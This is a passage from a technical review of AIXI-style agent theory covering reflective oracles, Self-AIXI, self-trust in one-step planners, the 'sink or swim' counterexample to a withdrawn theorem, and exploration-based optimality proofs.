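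In *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, also from 2015, Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor extended the idea to agents that act over many steps. They stated that such agents have an optimal policy computable with the oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein first proved this in 2016. They also showed that a class of policies could contain all computable policies as well as the best replies to beliefs about that class.

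This seemed to conflict with impossibility theorems about learning in games. One of them, by the economist John Nachbar, assumes that for every random policy in the class there is a deterministic one that always picks an action the random policy takes with at least some fixed probability. The oracle-based class violates this assumption because it includes a policy that, at step t, does the opposite of what the t-th machine is more likely to do. Every deterministic policy in the class is some machine in the enumeration, so this policy does the opposite of each one at some step.

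Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, judge that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they provide one. They also introduce *typed* oracles, which complete a machine's output to a distribution over actions if the machine represents a policy, or over percepts if it represents an environment. Their proof of limit computability extends to oracles with more than two output symbols.

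The 2023 work that introduced Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's policy belonged to the class over which it predicts its own actions, but gave no class for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues take the classes of all policies and all environments that are computable with a typed reflective oracle. They prove that each class contains a member that dominates the rest, and that an agent using these two members as its predictors has a policy in the policy class. This policy chooses randomly when actions tie. The theorem establishes the grain of truth but not that Self-AIXI acts optimally.

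### Joint and product mixtures with an oracle

To prove that the joint and product mixtures agree up to a constant factor when policies and environments are all oracle machines, Wyeth shows that each mixture dominates the other. With ζ as the mixture over policies and ψ as the mixture over environments, the product mixture is ψ^ζ. One machine can use ζ to produce actions and ψ to produce percepts, which puts ψ^ζ on the list of universes. For some constant c > 0,

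ρ(h) ≥ c · ψ^ζ(h).

For the opposite direction, one splits ρ in two. Its self-model is computable with the oracle, so it is one of the policies in ζ, with some weight ω(ρ). Its percept model is likewise one of the environments in ψ, with some weight w(ρ). Each mixture dominates its own member, and multiplying the two inequalities gives

ψ^ζ(h) ≥ ω(ρ) w(ρ) · ρ(h).

This second step is the one that can fail without the oracle.

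If ω(ρ) and w(ρ) are both 2^(−20), the product mixture loses at most 40 bits more than the joint one over a history of any length. Choosing between them therefore means choosing prior weights. In Wyeth's words, Self-AIXI can "approximately learn that it is an embedded agent", while self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not.

Prior weights can still determine what an agent does before it has much evidence. In a single round of the two-player example, an action-evidential agent with the joint predictor cooperates. A second agent might instead use a product mixture that gives the joint predictor's percept model a weight of 1/1000 and otherwise assigns probability 0.5 to the other player cooperating, whatever the agent does. This agent expects the other player to cooperate with probability about 0.5003 if it cooperates and 0.4997 if it defects. Cooperating is then worth about 1.50 and defecting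 about 3.00, so it defects. If the game has only one round, neither agent gets later evidence that could correct it.

The two mixtures can also keep disagreeing about an action the agent has never tried, because forty bits allows very different predictions about it.

### The Reflective Universal Inductor

In a reflective-oracle mixture, a machine that never halts still contributes predictions, but the oracle determines them, and they may be unrelated to the machine's program. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this does not affect the convergence theorem or the loss bound in computable environments. However, they regard it as a conceptual departure from Solomonoff induction and offer an alternative, the *Reflective Universal Inductor* (RUI).

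The RUI oracle answers questions only about the predictor ρ, which is the universal mixture over machines that can query this same oracle, and not about arbitrary machines. Given a history h, a possible next bit b and a fraction p, it returns whether ρ(b|h) is greater than p. As before, the answer may be random when the two are equal. The definition is again circular, and again a fixed point exists for any lower semicomputable universal prior, though it is not known whether there is only one. Machines that stall add nothing to later predictions, so ρ is a semimeasure, as in ordinary Solomonoff induction.

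The existence proof requires each machine to calculate, before writing each bit and without using the oracle, the greatest number of queries it will make for that bit. A machine can estimate a probability to within a thousandth in about ten queries, but it cannot always compute exact action values, because that may take infinitely many. The agents therefore plan k_t steps ahead at time t and choose an action whose value is within ε_t of the best. They don't need to detect ties, because either of two nearly equal actions will do.

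| | Reflective oracle | RUI oracle |
|---|---|---|
| A query is about | The output of any machine | The predictor's next bit |
| Probability lost when a machine stalls | Assigned to outputs by the oracle | Left out of the mixture |
| Priors that one oracle supports | Many | One |
| Queries for each output bit | Unlimited | Limited in advance |
| Planning | Exact, with no limit on how far ahead | Approximate, for a limited number of steps |

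For any computable choice of k_t and ε_t > 0, such an agent's policy is a machine of the permitted kind, and so is the universe that combines the agent with an environment obeying the restriction. The RUI therefore dominates the true process and converges to it along the actual history, as the reflective-oracle predictor does. If k_t grows without limit and ε_t shrinks to zero, the agent's planning also approaches full planning. The single prior matters when several agents share an oracle, because they must all start with the same beliefs.

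Kusum brings the two approaches closer together from the other direction. With a reflective oracle, one can choose the universal predictor so that the universes on the list are exactly those a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts. The predictor then contains all the information needed to reconstruct the list.

### Unlimited computation

Neither construction limits how much computation an agent uses. A reflective oracle is not computable, even if it is limit computable. The RUI limits the number of queries, but not the computation done between queries or needed to answer them. Wyeth has come to doubt that AIXI-style theory can directly address bounded reasoning, because an agent with unlimited computation has no reason to use a calculator or write down intermediate results.

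The oracle also has to be the same one throughout. Wyeth and colleagues find this requirement hard to justify for separate players, who would all need access to the same oracle. They consider it more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself, which can use one oracle to model both its own behaviour and its environment. The convergence results hold even if the real environment contains no oracle, but the agent must still be able to consult one.

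## When does relying on one's predicted future actions give optimal plans?

A one-step planner chooses an action by comparing the histories that could follow each option. The quality of its plans therefore depends on how well it predicts its own behaviour in situations it may never reach, even if its self-model becomes accurate along the history it actually produces.

### Exact self-knowledge

Let π be the one-step planner's policy, and suppose that its predictor is exactly right about both the environment and the agent:

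ρ(a|h) = π(a|h) and ρ(e|ha) = μ(e|ha)

for every history h and every action a, off-path histories included. Wyeth points out that π is then optimal, even though the agent optimizes only one action at a time.

To prove this for geometric discounting, write V(h) for the value V_ρ(h). Because the predictor is exact, V(h) is also the return that π really earns on average after h. The policy takes only actions with the highest action-value, so averaging over its predicted actions gives the same number as taking the maximum:

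V(h) = max_a Σ_e μ(e|ha) [(1−γ) r + γ V(hae)].

This is the Bellman equation for the optimal value V∗, so we only have to show that V and V∗ cannot be two different solutions. Let D be the largest gap V∗(h) − V(h) over all histories, or the least upper bound if no history attains it. The maxima in the two equations differ by at most the largest difference for any single action. The immediate rewards are the same in both, so only the later values can differ, and γ discounts them:

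V∗(h) − V(h) ≤ γD.

Since this holds for every h, D ≤ γD. But D lies between 0 and 1 and γ is less than 1, so D must be zero. This result is closely related to the one-shot deviation principle in game theory: if no single departure from a plan improves it, then no series of departures does either.

The two-lever machine shows why the condition has to include off-path histories. Suppose the agent knows how the machine works but predicts that it will always pull Left, even after a pull of Right. With γ = 0.9, it values Right at 0.45 and Left at 0.5, so it pulls Left forever. Its prediction is correct about everything that happens and wrong only about what would follow a pull of Right. After that pull, the machine would pay 1 for each further pull of Right, so the agent would value Right at 0.55 and Left at 0.5, and would keep pulling Right. An agent that knew it would do this would value the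 first pull of Right at 0.9 and make it.

The proof still works if the agent doesn't know its environment. If ψ is the agent's mixture of environments, and ρ matches ψ joined to π at every history, the same steps show that π is optimal under the agent's beliefs about the environment. According to Wyeth, the construction of the first reflective version of AIXI implicitly relied on this reasoning.

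Small errors do little harm either, provided that they are small everywhere. Suppose that Q_ρ(h, a) is within η of the true action-value Q^π_μ(h, a) for every history and action. Whatever π chooses is then within 2η of the best action, judged by what π would really earn afterwards. Repeating the argument above gives D ≤ γD + 2η, so the agent loses at most

2η / (1−γ).

With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.02.

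The proof assumes that the agent remembers its earlier actions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes an agent that presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is its second choice. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. The agent follows an early version of updateless decision theory, which picks the response to each observation separately, using the agent's original beliefs.

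If the agent expects to press red on the other occasion, red is the better choice each time. It then presses red twice, as it expected, and earns $5 instead of the $10 it would get for pressing green twice. It presses green only if it thinks the chance of pressing green on the other occasion is above 1/3. If it could remember its first press, it would see after pressing green that pressing green again pays $10 and pressing red pays nothing. Knowing this in advance, it would press green at the start.

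### Wyeth's proposed theorem

A universal predictor cannot have exact self-knowledge, because it gives some weight to every universe on its list. In July 2025, Wyeth proposed a theorem for an agent that merely has high credence in the correct description of itself. He has since marked the theorem as broken and does not think it is true as stated.

The correct description is the universe μ^π, in which the agent follows its one-step rule in the true environment. For a deterministic environment μ, the theorem claimed that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if

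ρ(h) ≥ (1−δ) · μ^π(h) for every history h,

then the value of π is within ε of optimal. If in addition there is never a tie for the best action and discounting is geometric, π was supposed to stay within ε of optimal at all later times. In Wyeth's summary, "If you are locally optimizing and expect to continue, you are nearly globally optimal."

A tiny change in ρ can switch the agent from one action to another, so continuity alone does not give this result. Wyeth instead tried to show that each action π takes is nearly as good as the best one, and then that the small losses add up to a small total.

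Two lemmas were to establish that the agent's estimates are close to the optimal action-values. Let T be the number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry less than ε of the total weight. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, T is about 45. Lemma 1 claims that the agent does not underestimate an action by much:

Q_ρ(h, a) ≥ Q∗_μ(h, a) − ε − Tδ.

With δ = 0.0001, the underestimate would be at most about 0.015. According to Lemma 2, the agent also does not overestimate an action by much. Wyeth only sketches the proof, arguing that no policy can do much better than the optimum as long as the agent's percept forecasts are close to the truth.

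He also argued that the agent's credence in μ^π would stay high once it was high enough, and called this a "basin of attraction" for self-trust. In a deterministic environment, percepts never count against μ^π, and the agent's actions do so only when two of them tie and the agent picks at random. A rival hypothesis that happens to predict the pick then gains on μ^π. For example, a rival that correctly predicts ten fair coin flips gains a factor of 1,024, which reduces odds of a million to one in favour of μ^π to about a thousand to one.

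Higher starting odds therefore protect μ^π for longer, and if there are no ties the odds never fall. On average μ^π predicts the agent's own actions best, so if a rival's predictions happened to be right for a long run, the flips would not look random. Wyeth notes an unexpected connection here with algorithmic randomness.

The error is in the proof of Lemma 1. The proof starts from the value of continuing with π and replaces it with a maximum over the next action, then over the action after that, and so on for T steps, subtracting a small amount each time. Wyeth explains that this expansion fails because the agent can undervalue off-path actions. The agent may then never take those actions, and so may not achieve the maximum that the proof attributes to it.

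An earlier step in the proof has the same weakness. It splits ρ into μ^π, with weight 1−δ, and a remainder with weight δ, and keeps these weights when evaluating an action a. But the joint predictor updates on the action, so if π never takes a after h, the weight of μ^π drops to zero. The agent then estimates a from the remainder alone, however small the remainder's weight was before.

Certainty and near-certainty thus differ sharply. In the exact case, we stipulated what the agent predicts after actions that it never takes. When δ is a billionth, the agent instead derives those predictions from the other hypotheses by Bayes' rule, and they may be inaccurate. The bound of 2η/(1−γ) requires good estimates for every action, but high credence in μ^π ensures them only for the actions that π takes.

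### Sink or swim

Wyeth illustrates the problem with an example he credits to Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher. An agent on one island would like to be on another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. It would much rather stay on its island than drown. The best policy is to jump in and swim.

Suppose that the agent decides only once whether to jump, and that staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. A one-step planner that predicts it would swim with probability p after jumping values jumping at p, so it jumps only if p is above 0.5. (If the jump itself takes a step without reward, and γ is 0.9, p must be above about 0.56.) Once in the water, the agent would certainly swim, because it knows that swimming leads to 1 and sinking to 0, but it still stays on the shore if p is too low.

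Now let the predictor contain two hypotheses. Both describe the islands and the water correctly.

- With weight 1−δ, the agent follows its actual policy, which stays on the island but would swim if it were in the water.
- With weight δ, the agent jumps and then swims only one time in ten.

To evaluate jumping, the agent conditions on having jumped. The correct description of its policy gives jumping probability zero, so only the other hypothesis remains. Under that hypothesis, the agent would swim with probability 0.1, so it values jumping at 0.1 and stays, whether δ is 0.01 or a billionth. Staying raises the weight of the correct description from 1−δ to 1, but does not correct the agent's estimate of what would have followed a jump.

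The example satisfies the assumptions of the theorem's main claim. The environment is deterministic, the predictor gives weight 1−δ to the true universe, and the one-step rule selects that universe's policy both on the shore and in the water. Yet the agent earns 0.5 where it could earn 1, so no choice of δ brings it within 0.1 of optimal.

The example uses only two hypotheses, whereas the theorem concerns a universal mixture, which includes every hypothesis on the list. We can extend the example by giving all the remaining hypotheses a combined weight of δ². After a jump they have at most about a fraction δ of the total weight, so jumping is still worth little more than 0.1. The example therefore counts against the theorem's claim as well as its proof.

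### Why overestimates do less damage

The opposite error tends to correct itself. Suppose an action is really worth 0.2 and the alternative 0.5, but a hypothesis with weight δ predicts that the agent will take the first action and receive 1. If the agent's rule never selected this action, conditioning on it would leave only that hypothesis. The action would then appear to be worth 1, so the rule would select it.

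With a reflective oracle, the consistent outcome is that the agent takes the action with probability about 1.7δ. This is just often enough for the correct description to keep some weight and bring the estimate down to 0.5, where the two actions tie. The expected loss is about δ/2. An underrated action is not corrected this way, because the agent's reason for avoiding it also keeps the agent's self-description out of the estimate.

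### Several consistent self-predictions

Staying is not the only behaviour that fits the weights in sink or swim. The weight 1−δ belongs to a program that applies the one-step rule, and what this program does depends on the oracle's answers. Let y be the probability that the program jumps. After a jump, the predicted probability of swimming is

[(1−δ)y + 0.1δ] / [(1−δ)y + δ].

This exceeds 0.5 when y is above 0.8δ/(1−δ), or about 0.008 if δ is 0.01. So if the agent expects never to jump, not jumping is optimal by its own estimates. If it is certain that it will jump, jumping doesn't contradict its self-description, so it predicts that it will swim with probability 0.991, and it jumps. It may also be exactly indifferent and jump with probability 0.008. All three solutions are consistent, and the definition of a reflective oracle permits any of them. The machine that repeats the oracle's answer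 also had three consistent solutions.

Wyeth suggests that *cooperative oracles* might repair the theorem. *Cooperative oracles introduction* describes a cooperative oracle as a reflective oracle that selects among the consistent solutions. Roughly, it selects one that is Pareto optimal for the machines involved in a computation, meaning that no other solution would be better for one machine without being worse for another. It must still report the machines' outputs correctly, and the machines still follow their programs. In sink or swim, if only the agent's return counts, such an oracle would select the solution in which the agent jumps and swims.

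If this is extended to a universal predictor, the oracle may take into account the interests of irrelevant machines. In a prisoner's dilemma between two machines, a cooperative oracle ignores a third machine that would benefit if both defected, because the two players' programs do not refer to the third. But a universal predictor averages over every machine, so an agent whose program refers to the predictor indirectly refers to all of them. It isn't clear how the oracle would leave out the machines that have nothing to do with the agent's welfare.

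The theory of cooperative oracles is also incomplete. *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* notes that the existing results are in a different setting from the usual ones on reflective oracles. It translates the existence proof from a space of strategies to a space of functions, which leaves a further step. Garrabrant, who introduced cooperative oracles with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, later told a reader that he did not intend to return to the subject and referred them to Diffractor.

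There is no sign of a repair by other means in the titles Wyeth published between the theorem and mid-August 2026, or in the later instalments of his series *AIXI Agent foundations*.

### Changing the planner

The agent can also avoid the trap by planning more of its actions itself. In sink or swim, planning two steps is enough, because the agent then assumes that it will choose the best action in the water and so values jumping at 1. In general, the planned steps must extend past the point where the agent doubts that it will act well. On the two-lever machine, an agent that was sure it would return to pulling Left needed three planned steps.

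Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's policy eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best response to its own beliefs if its planning horizon grows without limit, its calculation errors shrink to zero, and its predictor has a grain of truth and gives every history positive probability. If the number of planned steps is fixed, their proof also requires a condition on the values of off-path actions. Longer planning makes the agent rely less on its self-model, but does not make that model more accurate off the path.

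The agent could instead update on percepts alone, as Ortega does. It could then consider jumping without ruling out the description of its actual policy. With δ = 0.01, the agent would assign probability 0.991 to swimming and would jump.

For a one-step planner of this kind, a version of Wyeth's theorem does hold. In a deterministic environment, the weight of μ^π never falls below 1−δ on any history whose percepts the environment could produce, whatever the actions were. Each predicted action and each predicted percept is then off by at most δ in probability. The errors accumulate to

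η ≤ δ(1+γ)/(1−γ),

which is 19δ for γ = 0.9, and the earlier bound of 2η/(1−γ) applies. Since η goes to zero with δ, so does the loss. But such an agent gives up the evidence that its own actions provide, so it cannot treat an unexpected action of its own as a sign that something has gone wrong with it.

### Three things called trust

Self-trust can mean that an agent knows its decision rule, that it expects to follow the rule on the path it will actually take, or that it expects to follow the rule even after an unusual action. The agent in sink or swim has the first two kinds but not the third. With δ = 0.01, its probabilities on the shore are as follows.

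| What the agent trusts | Probability to look at | Value |
|---|---|---|
| That it has this decision rule | Weight of the correct self-description | 0.99 |
| That it will follow the rule on the actual path | Staying, as the rule requires | 0.99 |
| That it would follow the rule after an unusual action | Swimming, given a jump | 0.1 |

The agent can know its rule, which specifies an action for every situation, and still doubt that it would follow the rule in the water. It knows the rule only as a hypothesis with some probability, and that hypothesis predicts that it will stay. A jump would therefore be evidence that it does not follow the rule. The doubt would be reasonable if the agent found itself in the water against its own best judgement, since it might then make other mistakes too. The problem is that it applies the same reasoning to a jump it would make on purpose.

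Correctly predicting its own actions on the path it actually follows puts few limits on what an agent believes about other paths. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policy, there is a predictor that is right about everything that happens and still makes the policy a best response. For example, the agent may believe that any departure from its habits would bring disaster. Their result applies even to full planners, because the false beliefs can be about the environment. Sink or swim shows that an agent with perfectly accurate beliefs about its environment can fail in the same way if it has false beliefs about itself.

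Demski and colleagues say that one moment of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity and a specified set of possible modifications. By this standard, the agent on the shore does not trust itself. If offered a device that reliably forced it to swim after jumping, it would value jumping with the device at 1. It would give up almost half a unit of return to get the device, even though it would swim without it.

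Demski and colleagues prove that an agent choosing one response at a time will not strictly prefer to modify itself if two conditions hold. The first is that rewards depend on the agent's behaviour and not on how it arrives at that behaviour. The second, *policy coordination*, is that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's actual one, each of its actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Sink or swim violates policy coordination because "jump, then swim" is worth 1 and the actual policy 0.5, but jumping on its own looks worth only 0.1. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with their result because policy coordination comes close to assuming the trust they wanted to explain. They call it "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

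In a joint predictor, trust after an unusual action depends on hypotheses that have very little weight. Suppose we add one in which the agent jumps by mistake and then returns to its rule. Give this hypothesis weight δ₁, and give weight δ₂ to the one in which the agent jumps and swims one time in ten. If the agent's actual policy is to stay, the predicted probability of swimming after a jump is

(δ₁ + 0.1δ₂) / (δ₁ + δ₂).

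This is above 0.5 when δ₁ is more than 0.8δ₂. Staying would then no longer be consistent with the agent's rule, so the agent would jump. Its decision therefore depends on the ratio of the two weights, even if both are as small as a billionth.

A simplicity prior does not determine this ratio, because both hypotheses may have short descriptions and the choice of universal machine can favour either. Experience on the island may not determine it either. If the agent can jump every day, and both hypotheses give a jump the same small probability each day, then each day the agent stays is equally likely under both, and the ratio keeps its prior value until the agent jumps.

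## Can exploration replace self-trust?

An agent that never jumps into the water gets no evidence about what it would do there. If it sometimes jumped at random, it could find out. Kim and Lee use this idea to prove that a one-step planner can become nearly optimal in the long run without trusting itself in advance. Their proof replaces an earlier argument about Self-AIXI that relied on a doubtful assumption about actions the agent does not take.

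### The first convergence theorem for Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, with its separate mixtures ψ over environments and ζ over policies, takes the action with the highest Q^ζ_ψ(h, a), which is the expected return if it takes a now and then behaves as ζ predicts. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), argue that this agent eventually does as well as AIXI. Their main theorem is that, in every environment in the mixture,

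E[V∗_ψ(h) − V^π_ψ(h)] → 0,

where π is Self-AIXI's policy and the average is over the histories that π produces. Both values depend on the agent's beliefs about its environment, so the standard is AIXI's performance and not the best performance possible. An agent that wrongly believes the right lever never pays could meet this standard by pulling Left for ever.

The theorem assumes that π belongs to the class of policies in ζ, so ζ learns to predict the agent's actions along the actual history. The agent always takes the action that looks best, so if ζ kept predicting worse actions, the agent would keep outperforming its own predictions. The advantage of choosing one action afresh, max_a Q^ζ_ψ(h, a) − V^ζ_ψ(h), must therefore shrink to zero on average.

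A policy that no single change would improve much may still be far from optimal, as sink or swim shows. To rule this out, Catt and colleagues add another assumption. Let Δ(h) be the gap between the optimal value V∗_ψ(h) and the value of the predicted behaviour, V^ζ_ψ(h). For some α with 1 + α < 1/γ, and at all sufficiently late times, they require

E[max_a Σ_e ψ(e|ha) Δ(hae)] ≤ (1 + α) E[Δ(hae)].

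The left side is the average gap after the action that makes it largest, and the right side uses the action the agent takes. Catt and colleagues call a policy that meets this condition "sensible off-policy". With γ = 0.9, the gap after the worst action can be at most about 11 per cent larger than the gap after the action taken. If re-choosing a single action gains less than β on average, the average gap is then below β / (1 − γ(1 + α)), which is about 0.018 for β = 0.001 and α = 0.05.

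They "conjecture this plausible condition holds" for Self-AIXI, except in some exotic classes of environments, but do not prove it. The condition fails in a simple case, sink or swim. Suppose the agent can jump on any day, the jump takes no time, and the agent predicts that it would swim with probability 0.1 after jumping. The gap after another day on the island is about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the condition allows a gap of at most about 0.56 after a jump. The actual gap after a jump is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

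Wyeth objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". In this example, the condition amounts to assuming that an agent that has never jumped knows it would swim. The objection also applies in general. The condition forces the gap after untried actions to shrink whenever the gap along the actual path does, which is the part of the theorem that most needs a proof.

Two further results in the paper need more assumptions. To show that Self-AIXI matches AIXI in the true environment, Catt and colleagues assume that ψ learns what would happen under AIXI's policy, even though Self-AIXI is choosing the actions. They also show that Self-AIXI learns to act optimally in a class of environments if some sequence of policies does so, as Hutter had shown for AIXI. But they assume that the behaviour ζ predicts is eventually almost as good as those policies, and they had not found any interesting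 classes that satisfy all the assumptions.

### Experiments with a self-model

Catt and colleagues also compared two practical approximations. MC-AIXI plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. It predicts percepts with context tree weighting, an efficient way to mix models that look back over a limited history. At the end of each branch, it continues the simulation with random actions. MC-Self-AIXI is the same except that it predicts its own actions with a second context tree.

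Each agent ran once for 10,000 steps in each of five small tasks, with 500 simulations per decision. The table shows the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

| Task | MC-AIXI | MC-Self-AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Catt and colleagues count the last three tasks as wins for the self-model and the first two as showing no significant difference. With one run per task, the table does not show how much the results would vary between runs. The experiments also do not test the off-policy condition, because both agents search several steps ahead and both explore by acting at random with probability 0.2 × 0.999^t at step t. This probability falls from 20 per cent at the start to about 0.1 per cent at step 5,000. The results suggest that a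 self-model can make a limited search more effective, which is not what the theorem claims.

### Kim and Lee's proof

Kim and Lee change Self-AIXI's policy so that it takes the action with the highest Q^ζ_ψ(h, a) with probability 1 − τ, and otherwise picks from all the actions uniformly at random. Each of the |A| actions therefore always has a probability of at least τ/|A|. With two levers and τ = 0.1, for example, the agent has at least a 5 per cent chance of pulling Right.

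The proof starts from the merging of opinions. Let μ be the true environment and π the agent's policy, and let D(h) be the largest difference, over all future events, between the probability that the agent's mixtures assign after history h and the true probability under μ^π. If μ is in ψ's class and π is in ζ's class, D(h) tends to zero with probability one.

Random actions extend this accuracy to deviations. Suppose the deviation is to pull Right three times. With the numbers above, the agent does this by chance with probability at least 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If its predictions after three pulls of Right stayed badly wrong, D(h) could not fall much below 1/8,000 of the error. In general, for any fixed plan of k actions, the average error in the action-values at the end of the plan is at most

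2 · D(h) · (|A|/τ)^k.

The average is over the percepts that the true environment would produce under the plan. For fixed k, (|A|/τ)^k is constant, so the error tends to zero as D(h) does.

Once the action-values are accurate, the agent nearly always takes an action that is close to the best, given how it will really behave later. Its one-step gap is

g(h) = max_a Q^π_μ(h, a) − V^π_μ(h).

This is at most twice the error in the action-values plus 2τ, where the 2τ covers the loss from random actions.

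The last part of the proof turns these one-step gaps into a bound on the whole loss, G(h) = V∗_μ(h) − V^π_μ(h). If a is the action whose optimal value exceeds its value under π by the most, then

G(h) ≤ g(h) + γ Σ_e μ(e|ha) G(hae).

The same inequality applies to each G(hae) on the right. After L substitutions,

G(h) ≤ γ^L + g_0 + γ g_1 + … + γ^(L−1) g_(L−1),

where g_l is the average one-step gap after l steps of the deviation. With γ = 0.9 and L = 44, the first term is below 0.01. The histories in this chain may be off the path that the agent normally follows, which is why Catt and colleagues needed their condition. Kim and Lee don't need it, since the agent reaches every such history with positive probability and learns the values there.

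The conclusion is that for every environment μ in ψ's class, provided that π is in ζ's class,

limsup_{t→∞} [V∗_μ(h) − V^π_μ(h)] ≤ ε

with probability one. In other words, for any margin above ε, the loss eventually stays below that margin. Kim and Lee say only that ε depends on τ, but their steps give ε = 2τ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.001, the long-run loss is at most 0.02. With τ = 0.1, the bound is 2, which is useless because no loss can exceed 1.

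The theorem still needs a grain of truth, and the policy in ζ's class must include the random actions. A reflective oracle can provide this, since machines that consult it may flip coins. But the correct policy needs only a positive prior weight, not a high one.

This guarantee is stronger than the one Catt and colleagues sought, because it compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment. At the two-lever machine, an agent with τ = 0.1 pulls Right by chance about once in 20 steps. After two such pulls, which take about 40 steps on average, it has seen the lever pay and can rule out the hypothesis that it never pays. Self-trust would not have corrected this mistake, which is about the machine, not the agent.

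Kim and Lee mainly study another agent, AIQI, which has no model of its environment. It predicts its own return directly from the history and a candidate action, and otherwise explores in the same way. They prove an explicit version of the theorem for AIQI. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the exploration rate must be at most 0.001. The agent can add up rewards over 66 steps and round the total to one of 1,000 levels. Because it learns an action's return only after those 66 steps, it keeps a set of predictors that take turns, each receiving one return every 104 steps.

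AIQI's guarantee applies only if its own policy produced the history. Kim and Lee describe an environment that gives a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if the agent took action 1 throughout. The agent gets nothing if it starts with action 1 and then departs from it, and a smaller reward, say 0.3, if it starts with any other action. If AIQI learns by watching a predecessor that starts with action 1 but keeps taking it to the end only 15 per cent of the time, it will expect 0.15 from starting with action 1. When it takes over, it will therefore choose another action, although it could take action 1 throughout. As in sink or swim, the agent undervalues a good first action because of what it expects to happen next.

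### Sink or swim with random jumps

Suppose the agent on the island explores with τ = 0.1. It jumps with probability 0.05 even if its rule selects staying. In the water, it swims with probability 0.95 and sinks at random with probability 0.05. Its predictor gives weight 1 − δ to the correct description of this policy and weight δ to a rival description in which the agent always jumps and always sinks. Staying is still worth 0.5, so the rule selects jumping if the predicted chance of swimming is above 0.5.

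Without exploration, an agent that stayed would have ruled out its correct description by considering a jump. With exploration, the correct description gives a jump probability 0.05. For δ = 0.01, its weight after a jump is

0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 0.83.

The predicted chance of swimming is about 0.83 × 0.95, or 0.79, so the rule selects jumping. Staying is therefore no longer consistent with the agent's predictions of itself. Once the agent knows that its rule selects jumping, the predicted chance of swimming rises to 0.94.

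For δ = 0.1, the weight of the correct description falls to about 0.31 after a jump, and the predicted chance of swimming is 0.29. An agent that expects to stay will then stay, and one that expects to jump will jump, so two kinds of behaviour are again consistent. The dividing line is at δ ≈ 0.043, slightly below the chance of a random jump. With τ = 0.001, the agent would jump at once only if δ were below about 0.0005. An agent that explores less therefore needs more self-trust at the start.

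If the agent faces the same choice every day, experience corrects the larger doubt. The rival predicts with certainty that the agent will jump, so a single day on the island refutes it. A rival in which the agent jumps on half of all days takes a little longer to discount. With δ = 0.1, the predicted chance of swimming is 0.45 on the first day, so the agent normally stays. After one day without a jump, the predicted chance is 0.60, and the rule selects jumping.

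This works because a rival can gain weight from a jump only if it predicts jumps more often than the agent makes them, and such a rival loses weight every day without a jump. Random jumps also limit the rival's gain to a factor of 20. The factor would be infinite if the agent never jumped at random.

### What random actions cost

The agent that learns to jump still has a 5 per cent chance of sinking on each crossing. If it crossed once a day, it would more likely than not drown within 14 days. Lowering the exploration rate delays such accidents but does not prevent them. Suppose the agent always has one fatal action and one safe action available. With τ = 0.001, it takes the fatal action with probability at least 0.0005 at each step, so it has at least an even chance of dying within about 1,400 steps and eventually dies with probability one.

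The theorem is compatible with this outcome because it compares V∗_μ(h) with V^π_μ(h) after the history that actually occurred. Once the agent has drowned, even the best policy would earn nothing, so the loss is zero and the agent counts as optimal. The loss is also small before the accident, because with γ = 0.9 nearly all the value comes from the next few dozen steps, when the risk is still low.

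Catt and colleagues had avoided the stronger forms of asymptotic optimality partly for this reason. They point out that AIXI does not satisfy these forms, and cite work by Michael Cohen, Catt and Hutter for the claim that agents that do "die with certainty".

The theorem also does not limit how much the agent loses while it is learning. If the agent on the island had only one opportunity to jump, and δ were 0.1, it would probably stay and never find out that it should have jumped. Even with endless opportunities, the proof does not show when the loss becomes small. For AIQI with two actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.001, the proof requires the error in the agent's predictions to fall below about 10^(−129), because it allows for deviations of up to 39 steps, all made by chance. The agent may do well much earlier, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

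A smaller τ reduces the permanent loss and the risk of accidents, but it also makes the agent try long deviations far less often. If τ shrank to zero over time, the factor (|A|/τ)^k would grow without limit, and the proof would no longer work as it stands. Kim and Lee suggest studying more selective exploration, such as by agents that seek out information.

### Planning more steps instead

An agent that plans more steps itself doesn't need to explore at random. In a k-step planner, even a completely wrong self-model can change the estimate of an action's value by at most γ^k. With γ = 0.9 and k = 44, that is less than 0.01. If their horizon grows without limit, the planners described by Meulemans and colleagues can therefore approach full planning even if their self-models never improve off the path they take.

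For a fixed k, including k = 1, their proof needs its extra condition on off-path values, because the self-model can learn to predict k-step planning only in situations the agent reaches. Suppose that swimming to the other island takes ten strokes and the agent could sink at any of them. A two-step planner controls the jump and the first stroke and relies on its self-model for the other nine. If it predicts less than a one-half chance of completing them, it stays on the island, and its self-model never gets data on how the agent would plan in the water.

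Full planning is also a lower standard than Kim and Lee's, because it only requires the best response to the agent's own beliefs. But an agent that plans further ahead avoids the accidents caused by random actions.

### Exploration with a joint predictor

Kim and Lee prove their result for Self-AIXI's separate mixtures and for AIQI, but do not state it for a joint predictor ρ. Wyeth had remarked informally in 2025 that if every action always has some fixed minimum probability, the action-values of a joint predictor based on a reflective oracle converge to the true values.

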